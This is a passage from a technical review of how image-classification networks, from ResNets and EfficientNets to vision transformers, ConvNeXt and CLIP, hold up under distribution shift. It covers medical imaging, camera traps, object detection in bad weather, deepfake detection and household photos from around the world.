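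A flat line can also mean that a task is so easy that good and better networks score about the same. This is probably true of EuroSAT, where every network with more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet scored above 98.5%.

Models had more room to improve on the retinal photographs in APTOS. The models are scored by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and chance agreement scores about 0. The winning entry in the competition scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues found that stronger changes to the colour and geometry of the training images could alone raise the score by 0.03. With this augmentation, larger images and extra training photographs, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and ResNet-152, despite its 102 extra layers, scored 0.890.

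The winner of the cassava competition reported similar results. EfficientNet-B4 scored 89.5% and a MobileNet, a much smaller type of network, scored 89.4%. Combining both with a vision transformer raised the score to 91.3%.

The slope of 0.05 on the melanoma images is for AUROC. Plain accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely, but only 8.8% of the images show melanoma, so a program that always answers "benign" would be right 91.2% of the time.

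The 19 networks differ in design and training as well as size. Deeper versions of the same architecture did slightly better on the camera-trap and retinal images, while EfficientNets did slightly worse than other networks of similar ImageNet accuracy. Across all six datasets, the number of parameters did not predict performance well.

### Why earlier transfer results looked better

Five years earlier, a similar experiment had given almost the opposite result. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. When they kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a new final classifier, ImageNet accuracy correlated with average accuracy on the new tasks at 0.99. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.96.

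Fang and colleagues, including Simon Kornblith, who also worked on the earlier study, attribute the difference to the source of the images. All 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, often through the same search engines used to build ImageNet, and they show familiar subjects such as pets, cars, food and birds. Fang and colleagues used the features of a trained network to measure each dataset's distance from ImageNet, and found that the practical datasets were farther away than the web datasets. They caution that this distance is only a rough measure.

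They also checked some other explanations for the weaker correlation on the practical datasets. Having few categories does not seem to explain it, because CIFAR-10 also has few and their procedure reproduced the strong correlation there. The training sets were of similar size in the two studies. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets, which removes much of the variation that weakens the correlation on a single task, but this cannot explain the strong correlation on CIFAR-10 alone.

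Distance from ImageNet doesn't explain every case. The protein images look nothing like ordinary photographs, yet they had the steepest slope. The cassava pictures are ordinary photographs of leaves, and their slope was almost flat.

In the earlier study, label smoothing, dropout and two other common training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But with fixed weights, they changed accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

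Both studies measure how useful a network is as a starting point, because each network was also trained on images from the new task. Fang and colleagues tested the camera-trap networks only at locations that were also in the training set. A network that does well in these experiments could still fail at a location or hospital that supplied no training images.

### Chest X-rays and eye clinics

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested convolutional networks at hospitals outside their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, about 70% of them from the US National Institutes of Health, and trained networks on several groups of patients. The networks' performance at other sites varied. The experiment compares training data, so it does not show whether a larger network would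 have been more consistent.

A test that mixes hospitals can hide the problem. Suppose one hospital has pneumonia in 30% of its X-rays and another in 1%, and each supplies half of the images. A network that detects only the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner, could give every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. Its AUROC would be 0.78, even though it uses no information about the lungs. At a third hospital, where all the X-rays carry the same marker, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

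Performance can also fall within one institution. In a study of COVID-19 on chest X-rays, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.76 on images from the collection used to train the model, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. The two scores alone do not show whether changes in the patients, changes in the virus or a favourable split of the first collection caused the difference. The result comes from only one model, so it cannot show whether model size matters.

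In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics across Thailand. They observed its use, interviewed nurses, and identified social and environmental factors that affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Testing a model on stored photographs does not capture these factors. The study covered only one system and did not compare network sizes.

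The evidence on network size in medicine therefore comes mainly from other kinds of experiment. Besides reporting their own results on eyes and skin, Fang and colleagues cite three earlier medical imaging studies in which newer ImageNet networks also brought limited gains.

### New hospitals, cameras and years in WILDS

The WILDS benchmarks keep the training and test settings apart on purpose. Koh and colleagues describe each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. If P_d is the distribution of images from domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the images, the whole distribution is

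P = Σ_d q_d × P_d

A distribution shift changes the share of data that comes from each domain. In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in training. In subpopulation shift, they all do, but in different proportions.

Three of the ten datasets concern tissue, wildlife and satellite images:

| Dataset | Images | Domains | Training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 5 hospitals | Different hospitals |
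| iWildCam | 203,029 | 323 camera traps | Different cameras |
| FMoW | 523,846 | 5 regions in each of 16 years | Same regions, later years |

All the pictures from one camera trap share a background, which a network can use as a shortcut at that camera but not at a new one. The camera-trap test by Fang and colleagues allowed this shortcut, but iWildCam removes it by testing on pictures from new cameras. FMoW combines both types of shift by testing on images from new years and also recording accuracy on the worst region.

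Koh and colleagues report that models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse under distribution shift on every WILDS dataset, and that existing methods for handling the shift did not close the gap. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, ResNets lost about 17 points at Camelyon17's new hospital and 24 in FMoW's worst region, and larger ResNets did no better at the new hospital. WILDS provides a default model for each dataset, so its baseline results do not compare model sizes.

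These gaps do not show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with substantial drops. They examined and left out others where the shift made little difference, such as recognising objects in different locations in BDD100K, a collection of driving videos.

They also cite an earlier study in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

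### Detecting objects in snow, fog and darkness

A driving system has to find every car and pedestrian in a picture, not just name the main object. An object detector does this by drawing a labelled box around each one. Its backbone, usually a classification network such as a ResNet without the final layer, turns the picture into features. Its head then uses these features to place and label the boxes. A larger backbone or a better head can therefore improve the detector.

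In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to three detection datasets. They compared several backbones and heads on one of these, COCO, which contains everyday scenes. The table gives average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes badly.

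| Head | Backbone | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, narrower | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, wider | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% |

Corruption lowered the AP of the first four detectors by about 18 points each, regardless of backbone. The largest backbone gained 5.0 points on clean pictures and 5.2 on corrupted ones, so the loss from corruption stayed about the same. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern for every type of corruption except blur. The larger backbones look more robust only when robustness is measured by the share of AP kept rather than the points lost.

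The better head in the last row gained 4.9 points on clean pictures, almost as much as the largest backbone did, but only 2.5 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost.

They also trained the ResNet-50 detector on both the original COCO pictures and copies repainted in the style of random paintings. This raised AP on corrupted pictures from 18.2 to 20.4, slightly less than switching to ResNet-101 did, and lowered AP on clean pictures from 36.3 to 34.6. On COCO, a larger backbone was therefore the better choice for a user with enough compute to run it.

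Michaelis and colleagues used only a ResNet-50 backbone in their driving tests. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the detector fell from 36.4 to 12.2 AP under the 15 corruptions, a larger drop than on COCO. They note that street scenes contain many small objects. In realistic simulated fog, the detector scored 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 AP as the fog thickened. Adding repainted pictures to the training data raised the score in the thickest fog to 26.2 and barely changed the score in clear weather.

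The study then tested detectors on real weather in BDD100K. A detector trained on clear-weather pictures scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the "rainy" pictures show little more than a wet road, so the small effect of rain is weak evidence that the detector would be safe in a downpour. Darkness lowered the score more. A detector trained on daytime pictures scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, and training on repainted pictures raised the night score only to 22.5.

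The amount of change in the pixels did not reliably predict the drop in performance. Fog and brightness shifts alter almost every pixel but keep local patterns intact, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but reduced performance drastically.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In a deepfake video, a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Detectors face distribution shift because people keep inventing new ways to make the fakes. Facebook and its partners opened a competition in December 2019 to encourage better detectors. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data and the results.

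The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips of paid actors, of which 100,000 were deepfakes. During the competition, teams could check their detectors against a public test of 4,000 clips with different actors and one additional method of making fakes. A hidden test of 10,000 clips decided the final ranking. Half of these clips were made for the contest and half came from the internet.

Selim Seferbekov's team won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which 2,114 teams entered, with a detector built on EfficientNet-B7. It correctly classified 65.18% of the hidden test clips, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). A different detector had the best accuracy on the public test, 82.56%, so the 17-point gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much accuracy one network lost. Seferbekov's detector ranked fourth on the public test, and the team that finished second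 on the hidden test had ranked 37th on the public one.

The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which is the same as cross-entropy and punishes confident mistakes. A program that gives every clip a 50% chance of being fake has a loss of 0.693. Dolhansky and colleagues report the hidden results separately for the two kinds of video:

| Place | Networks used | Loss on contest videos | Loss on internet videos |
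|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet-B7 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | Xception | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | Several EfficientNets | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | EfficientNet, Xception, ResNet and a video network | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | Seven networks, three of them for video | 0.216 | 0.662 |

(Meta AI's summary states that all the winners used EfficientNets, whereas the paper lists Xception, another convolutional network, for second place.)

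The five winning detectors did well on contest videos, even though the actors were new. On internet videos they were hardly better than a program that always answers 50%, and the third-placed team's detector was slightly worse. Some of what the detectors had learned did carry over, since the best ones reached an AUROC of 0.734 on the internet videos, which means they ranked fakes above real videos more often than not. Some of the loss therefore probably came from misplaced confidence.

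Among these five teams, those with better scores on contest videos tended to have worse scores on internet videos. This may be a selection effect, since a team with a mediocre score on one half could reach the top five only with a good score on the other. Across all submissions, detectors that did well on contest videos also tended to do well on internet videos.

The organisers had added distractions to many clips, including social media-style filters, and their effects were sometimes hard to predict. A flower crown covering part of the forehead caused more trouble than any other distraction, while a dog's nose placed over the nose and mouth was among the easiest to handle.

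Even a good detector would raise many false alarms in normal use. Dolhansky and colleagues note that there may be fewer than one deepfake per million videos in practice. They therefore also measured a weighted precision,

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

where TP is the number of fakes caught, FP is the number of real videos wrongly flagged, and α corrects for how much rarer fakes are outside the test. A detector that catches 90 fakes and flags 10 real videos has an ordinary precision of 90%. With α = 100, which is still far milder than one in a million, its weighted precision is 8%.

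The competition did not isolate the effect of size, because teams chose their own networks, augmentations and combinations. Most of the winners who used EfficientNets picked the largest version, B7, but nobody tested the same detector with a smaller one. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that most detectors in a later competition missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms, and attributes this to unfamiliar types of fake. More varied training data seemed to help.

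### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Everyday objects also look different from one country to another. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's monthly income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it to test five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and a ResNet-101 with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Each system gave five answers per picture, and people judged whether any matched the label.

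All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. When shown bars of soap from a home in Nepal, every system labeled them "food".

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes in the training data. Location data from the photo website Flickr show that ImageNet has far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. ImageNet's builders also worked from English words, and a search for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from the same search in English. The study did not vary the size of the networks, and the companies' services may differ in many other ways.

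Some of the gap comes from Dollar Street's labels, which often describe what an object is for. DeVries and colleagues mention pots used to keep food cool that are labelled "refrigerator". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label with the object's usual name. An ImageNet classifier that does not call the mat a bed is wrong by the original label, but it may have recognised the object correctly.

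Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether better ImageNet networks had narrowed such gaps in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* They ran 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a set of 61,000 pictures of household objects from six regions. The models ranged from ResNets to CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned pictures from the web.

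A one-point gain in ImageNet accuracy went with gains of 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet, two of the usual robustness tests. On Dollar Street, which tests recognition of household objects from around the world, average accuracy rose by only 0.53 points.

On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Accuracy rose in both regions but almost twice as fast in Europe. The gap averaged 14.5 points for the ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were smaller, at 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the CLIP model, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict whether the gap would grow or shrink.

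Low accuracy limits how large a gap in percentage points can be, as it did for AlexNet's losses on ImageNet-C. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60% in Europe and from 15% to 45% in Africa, the gap would triple from 5 points to 15, although African accuracy would stay at three quarters of European accuracy. The tripling therefore exaggerates how much worse the imbalance became, but it does show that higher ImageNet accuracy does not remove the gap by itself.

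The 98 models differ in architecture, training data and size, so the trend across them does not isolate the effect of size. Richards and colleagues still conclude that scaling is not enough for consistent accuracy across regions. In early experiments, they retrained only a model's last layer on more representative images, which reduced the accuracy gap between regions by more than two thirds on both datasets.

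## Transformers, later convolutional networks and web-scale data, 2020 to today

In 2020, vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, began to overtake convolutional networks on ImageNet. Training sets also grew, from ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs to hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Accuracy under distribution shift rose too, and researchers disagreed about how much of the rise came from the architecture, the training recipe or the data.

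### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which adapts a type of network designed for text. A typical ViT divides a 224×224 photograph into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels. The network multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to produce a new list of numbers, then adds information about the patch's position.

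In a self-attention layer, each patch i uses learned weights to compute a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all of them lists of numbers. Its output is a weighted average of the values of all patches:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij × v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of each key, and the weights a_ij come from the softmax function. If a patch's scores for three patches are 2, 1 and 0, then 66.5% of its output comes from the first, 24.5% from the second and 9.0% from the third.

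A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image and combines only neighbouring positions. A transformer's attention weights depend on the image, and each patch can use information from the whole image in the first layer. This takes a lot of computation for large images, because doubling the height and width gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs to compare.

In the original tests, ViTs and ResNets were both pretrained on 300 million JFT images. The ViTs needed about a quarter to half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same average performance on five datasets.

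### Transformers against ResNets with matched training

Several early studies concluded that transformers were also more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies had compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size, or had trained the two differently. They instead trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, for 100 epochs each. The two models reached almost equal ImageNet accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

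The transformer's advantage under deliberate attack disappeared when both networks used the same activation function. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 classified 26.4% of images correctly under a strong combination of attacks, while DeiT-S classified 35.5% correctly. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. When Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50, it also reached 35.5%.

Another attack covers up to a tenth of the picture with textured patches. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 19.7% of these pictures and DeiT-S 47.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes parts of one photograph into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

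On shifted images, the transformer kept a lead:

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, basic recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, most robust recipe | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S, 100 epochs | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8% | 11.9% |
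| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8% | 15.1% |

(Bai and colleagues call the ImageNet-C figures mCE. They are probably plain error rates, because a ResNet-50 normally has an mCE of about 77 and an error rate of about 61%.)

The better recipe closed about half of the gap on ImageNet-C and a third of the gap on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is an unfair test here because it consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The results on corrupted and repainted images are better evidence. With 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S still did better on both than a ResNet twice its size with about the same standard accuracy.

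Bai and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to reproduce DeiT-S's confidences. The ResNet-50 reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but its error on ImageNet-C was 54.2%, six points above its teacher's. When they instead trained DeiT-S to learn from a ResNet-50, it became more robust than its teacher. They concluded that the advantage came from the transformer's architecture, particularly self-attention.

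### Convolutional networks with transformer features

A transformer differs from a ResNet in more than self-attention. Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie were also among the researchers who tested the other differences. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained convolutional networks of about the same size as DeiT-S with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, and made three changes to their design:

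- **Patches:** The first layer cuts the image into separate 16×16 patches, as a ViT does. A ResNet starts with overlapping 7×7 filters.
- **Larger filters:** Depthwise filters grow from 3×3 to as much as 11×11, so each layer covers a wider area.
- **Fewer steps between convolutions:** Each block keeps one activation function and one normalisation layer instead of three of each.

The table covers one of the four block designs tested. All the networks use between 4.1 and 4.7 billion operations. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories.

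| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| ResNet with depthwise blocks | 79.7% | 47.9% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| The same, with 16×16 patches | 77.9% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| The same, with all three changes | 79.2% | 40.9% | 48.7% | 35.2% |

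The finished network used no attention, yet it outperformed DeiT-S on every shifted test. Cutting the image into patches improved all the shifted results but lowered standard accuracy by 1.8 points, so higher standard accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues do not establish why patches help.

In this block design, standard accuracy was 80.1% when the one remaining ReLU came after the second convolution, but below 69% when it came after the first or third.

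The approach also worked at a larger size, although with a different training recipe. A network with 17.1 billion operations had an ImageNet-C error of 35.1%, compared with 37.9% for the transformer DeiT-B, at nearly the same standard accuracy (81.9% and 81.8%). Attention is therefore not necessary for the robustness that Bai and colleagues had found in transformers.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

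Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, made a similar series of changes to raise standard accuracy. Their model was Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. They began with ResNet-50 and kept each change for the next step:

| Step | ImageNet accuracy | FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| Modern training recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% | 4.1 |
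| More blocks in the third stage | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolutions | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| 96 channels instead of 64 in the first stage | 80.5% | 5.3 |
| Blocks that expand the channels, as in MBConv | 80.6% | 4.6 |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| 7×7 filters | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6% | 4.2 |
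| One activation function per block | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| One normalisation layer per block | 81.4% | 4.2 |
| Layer normalisation | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% | 4.5 |

The result, ConvNeXt-T, was 0.7 points more accurate than the Swin transformer that uses the same amount of compute. The new training recipe alone accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained over the original ResNet-50. Most of the design changes added less than a point each, and none was new on its own.

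Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the image being classified, whereas batch normalisation uses constants from the training images. This could help with fog or low contrast. But Liu and colleagues tested only finished networks on shifted images, so their results do not isolate the effect of this step:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
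|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 81.2% | 62.0 | 21.6% | 41.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 82.1% | 53.2 | 24.2% | 47.2% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 83.4% | 54.4 | 35.8% | 46.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 83.8% | 46.8 | 36.7% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Full collection | 86.8% | 43.1 | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Full collection | 87.8% | 38.8 | 69.3% | 68.2% |

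The "full collection" is all of ImageNet, including the categories outside the contest's 1,000. Networks trained on it also took 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, so comparing the two versions of ConvNeXt-B does not isolate the effect of the extra data. Together, the extra data and higher resolution added 13.6 points on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys. Enlarging ConvNeXt-B from 89 million to 350 million parameters then added 3.3 points.

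RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness, did better than ConvNeXt-T on corrupted images, with an mCE of 49.4 compared with 53.2, at about the same standard accuracy. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and the best transformers in robustness or reliability. Both types had the same weaknesses, including a reliance on textures and backgrounds.

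### Convolutional networks at transformer scale

The original claim that transformers use computation more efficiently was based on a comparison with ResNets from 2015. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks. They trained these on JFT-4B, about 4 billion labelled images, after removing near-duplicates of ImageNet images.

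Across networks of different depths and widths, the best loss L on new JFT images fell with the training computation C roughly as

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of computation therefore multiplied the loss by the same factor, as researchers had already found for language models. The most efficient approach was to increase the network's size and the number of epochs at the same rate.

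The largest NFNet reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 processor-core hours of training on JFT and further training on ImageNet. The best NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8%. Smith and colleagues estimate that a transformer with 90.2% accuracy would need 120,000 core hours on the same processors, though NFNets had been optimised for these processors. They conclude that computation and data matter more than the choice between two sensible designs. They did not test the networks on shifted images, so this conclusion applies only to standard accuracy.

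### CLIP and training on captions

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of categories. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same with a caption. Training makes the two lists similar for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. If s_ij is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j in a batch, the loss for picture i is

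loss_i = −ln( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the captions in the batch as the categories. CLIP also computes the loss for matching each caption to one of the pictures in the batch.

To classify an ImageNet picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a strawberry", and chooses the closest. It needs no training on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

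Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP models lose only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues describe CLIP and its relatives as the first models with large effective robustness on both ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They also report that CLIP's developers tested different architectures and model sizes and found that neither affected this robustness.

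### Which part of CLIP made it robust

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes. (Alex Fang also led the 2023 study of practical tasks described earlier.)

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures with these captions, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the label-trained network reached 48.7%. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of network fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting caption training with CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

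Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training gives effective robustness. They trained a ViT on the pictures alone, teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same photograph. Next, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and used the 1.7 million matches as ordinary labels.

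| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then category labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, although the second did not use a language model. The choice of training images mattered more than learning from text.

CLIP's text prompts and loss function also failed to explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt sentences and category names, and any apparent gain in robustness came from lower standard accuracy, as it does when a classifier mixes in random guesses. Methods that use a loss similar to CLIP's but train only on ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness.

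Their evidence on the number of training pictures is weaker. They rely on experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues that made training sets smaller. Those experiments do not show what happens between 1 million and 400 million pictures.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training images, and that captions help mainly by making diverse images easier to collect. They do not identify which images are responsible. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

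### Comparing networks with different training data

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet test set resembles the training data of a network trained on ImageNet, but it is itself a shift for CLIP, which was trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this mismatch.

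Suppose two networks both score 70% on a new collection of photographs. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 80% on ImageNet's test pictures. The second was trained on web pictures and scores 75% on ImageNet and 85% on held-out pictures from its own web collection. Compared with their ImageNet scores, the web-trained network drops 5 points and the ImageNet-trained network drops 10. Compared with its score on the held-out web pictures, the web-trained network drops 15.

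Some of CLIP's advantage could arise this way, as it did for the networks that Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. A fairer comparison would account for each network's accuracy on both ImageNet and web pictures.

The problem affects explanations of why CLIP loses little accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. A user can still choose between CLIP and another network by comparing their scores on a particular set of pictures.

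Fang and colleagues also cite evidence that effective robustness falls steadily as CLIP-like models train further on ImageNet. A 2025 benchmark of generated images illustrates that this training can still be worthwhile.

### Gradual shifts in generated images

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to apply realistic shifts in small steps. For each shift, such as snow, they trained a small set of additional weights and added them to the generator's own weights:

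θ_new = θ + s × θ_snow

The benchmark has 192,168 pictures in 100 ImageNet categories, with 14 shifts in style or weather. The strength of a shift is given by s. For snow, the generator produces an ordinary picture at s = 0 and heavy snow at s = 2.5. The additional weights take effect only after the first quarter of generation, which keeps the object's outline similar.

The table gives some of the results for more than 40 networks, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. As in ImageNet-C, the relative error counts only the increase in errors caused by the shift.

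| Network | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 80.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 35.9 | 68.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| DeiT3-S | 40.0 | 74.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 35.3 | 58.3 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 42.0 | 23.0 |
| The same, further trained on ImageNet | 28.2 | 48.2 |

Larger networks generally had lower relative errors, but ResNet-152 made about as many errors in total as ResNet-18. At the highest severity, their accuracies were 73% and 72%. At the B size, DeiT3, an improved version of DeiT, had a lower relative error than ConvNeXt but made more errors in total.

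Dünkel and colleagues also checked whether size helped the DeiT3 networks beyond its effect on standard accuracy. The partial correlation between size and accuracy on shifted images, which removes what standard accuracy predicts about both, was −0.36. They concluded that higher standard accuracy, not the number of parameters, explained the larger networks' better results. The DeiT3 family has only five sizes, so this is limited evidence about networks in general.

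Rankings also changed with the severity of the shift. A ViT did better than the other architectures on pictures with a slight painting style but worse when the style was strong. A network with the best average score can therefore fail at the severity a user cares about.

Further training on ImageNet made CLIP lose more accuracy under the shifts, raising its relative error from 23.0 to 48.2, but lowered its total error from 42.0 to 28.2.

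CLIP may have had some advantage in this test because it helped select the pictures. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels, to remove generated pictures that no longer showed the intended object. This filter could also have removed difficult but valid pictures that CLIP fails to recognise. Human checks found that only 1% of the remaining pictures showed the wrong object, but it is impossible to tell from those pictures which valid ones were removed.

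Dünkel and colleagues also report that pretraining without labels improves robustness more than pretraining on a larger labelled dataset. Their baseline, a standard ViT-B/16, had a relative error of 92.6. Pretraining on more labelled images lowered this to 72.2, and the best label-free method lowered it to 63.6. But DeiT3-B, which has the same basic architecture, reached 61.0 with only ImageNet's labelled images and a better training recipe. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the value of label-free pretraining because its baseline is weak.

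### Are the old corruptions still new?

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on image corruptions absent from their training data. Collections of web pictures can contain plenty of blurred, compressed and snowy photographs, so a network trained on them may do well because it was trained on similar corruptions. This could partly explain the Instagram networks' low mCE. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a test set intended to be out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data, and also tested people.

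Size, data and training recipe also tend to change together in published models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares 326 public classifiers on several measures of quality, reduces this problem by comparing, for each design choice, only models that are available in every version under study. For example, when it measures the effect of adversarial training, it leaves out architectures that have no adversarially trained version.

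### EfficientNets beside newer networks

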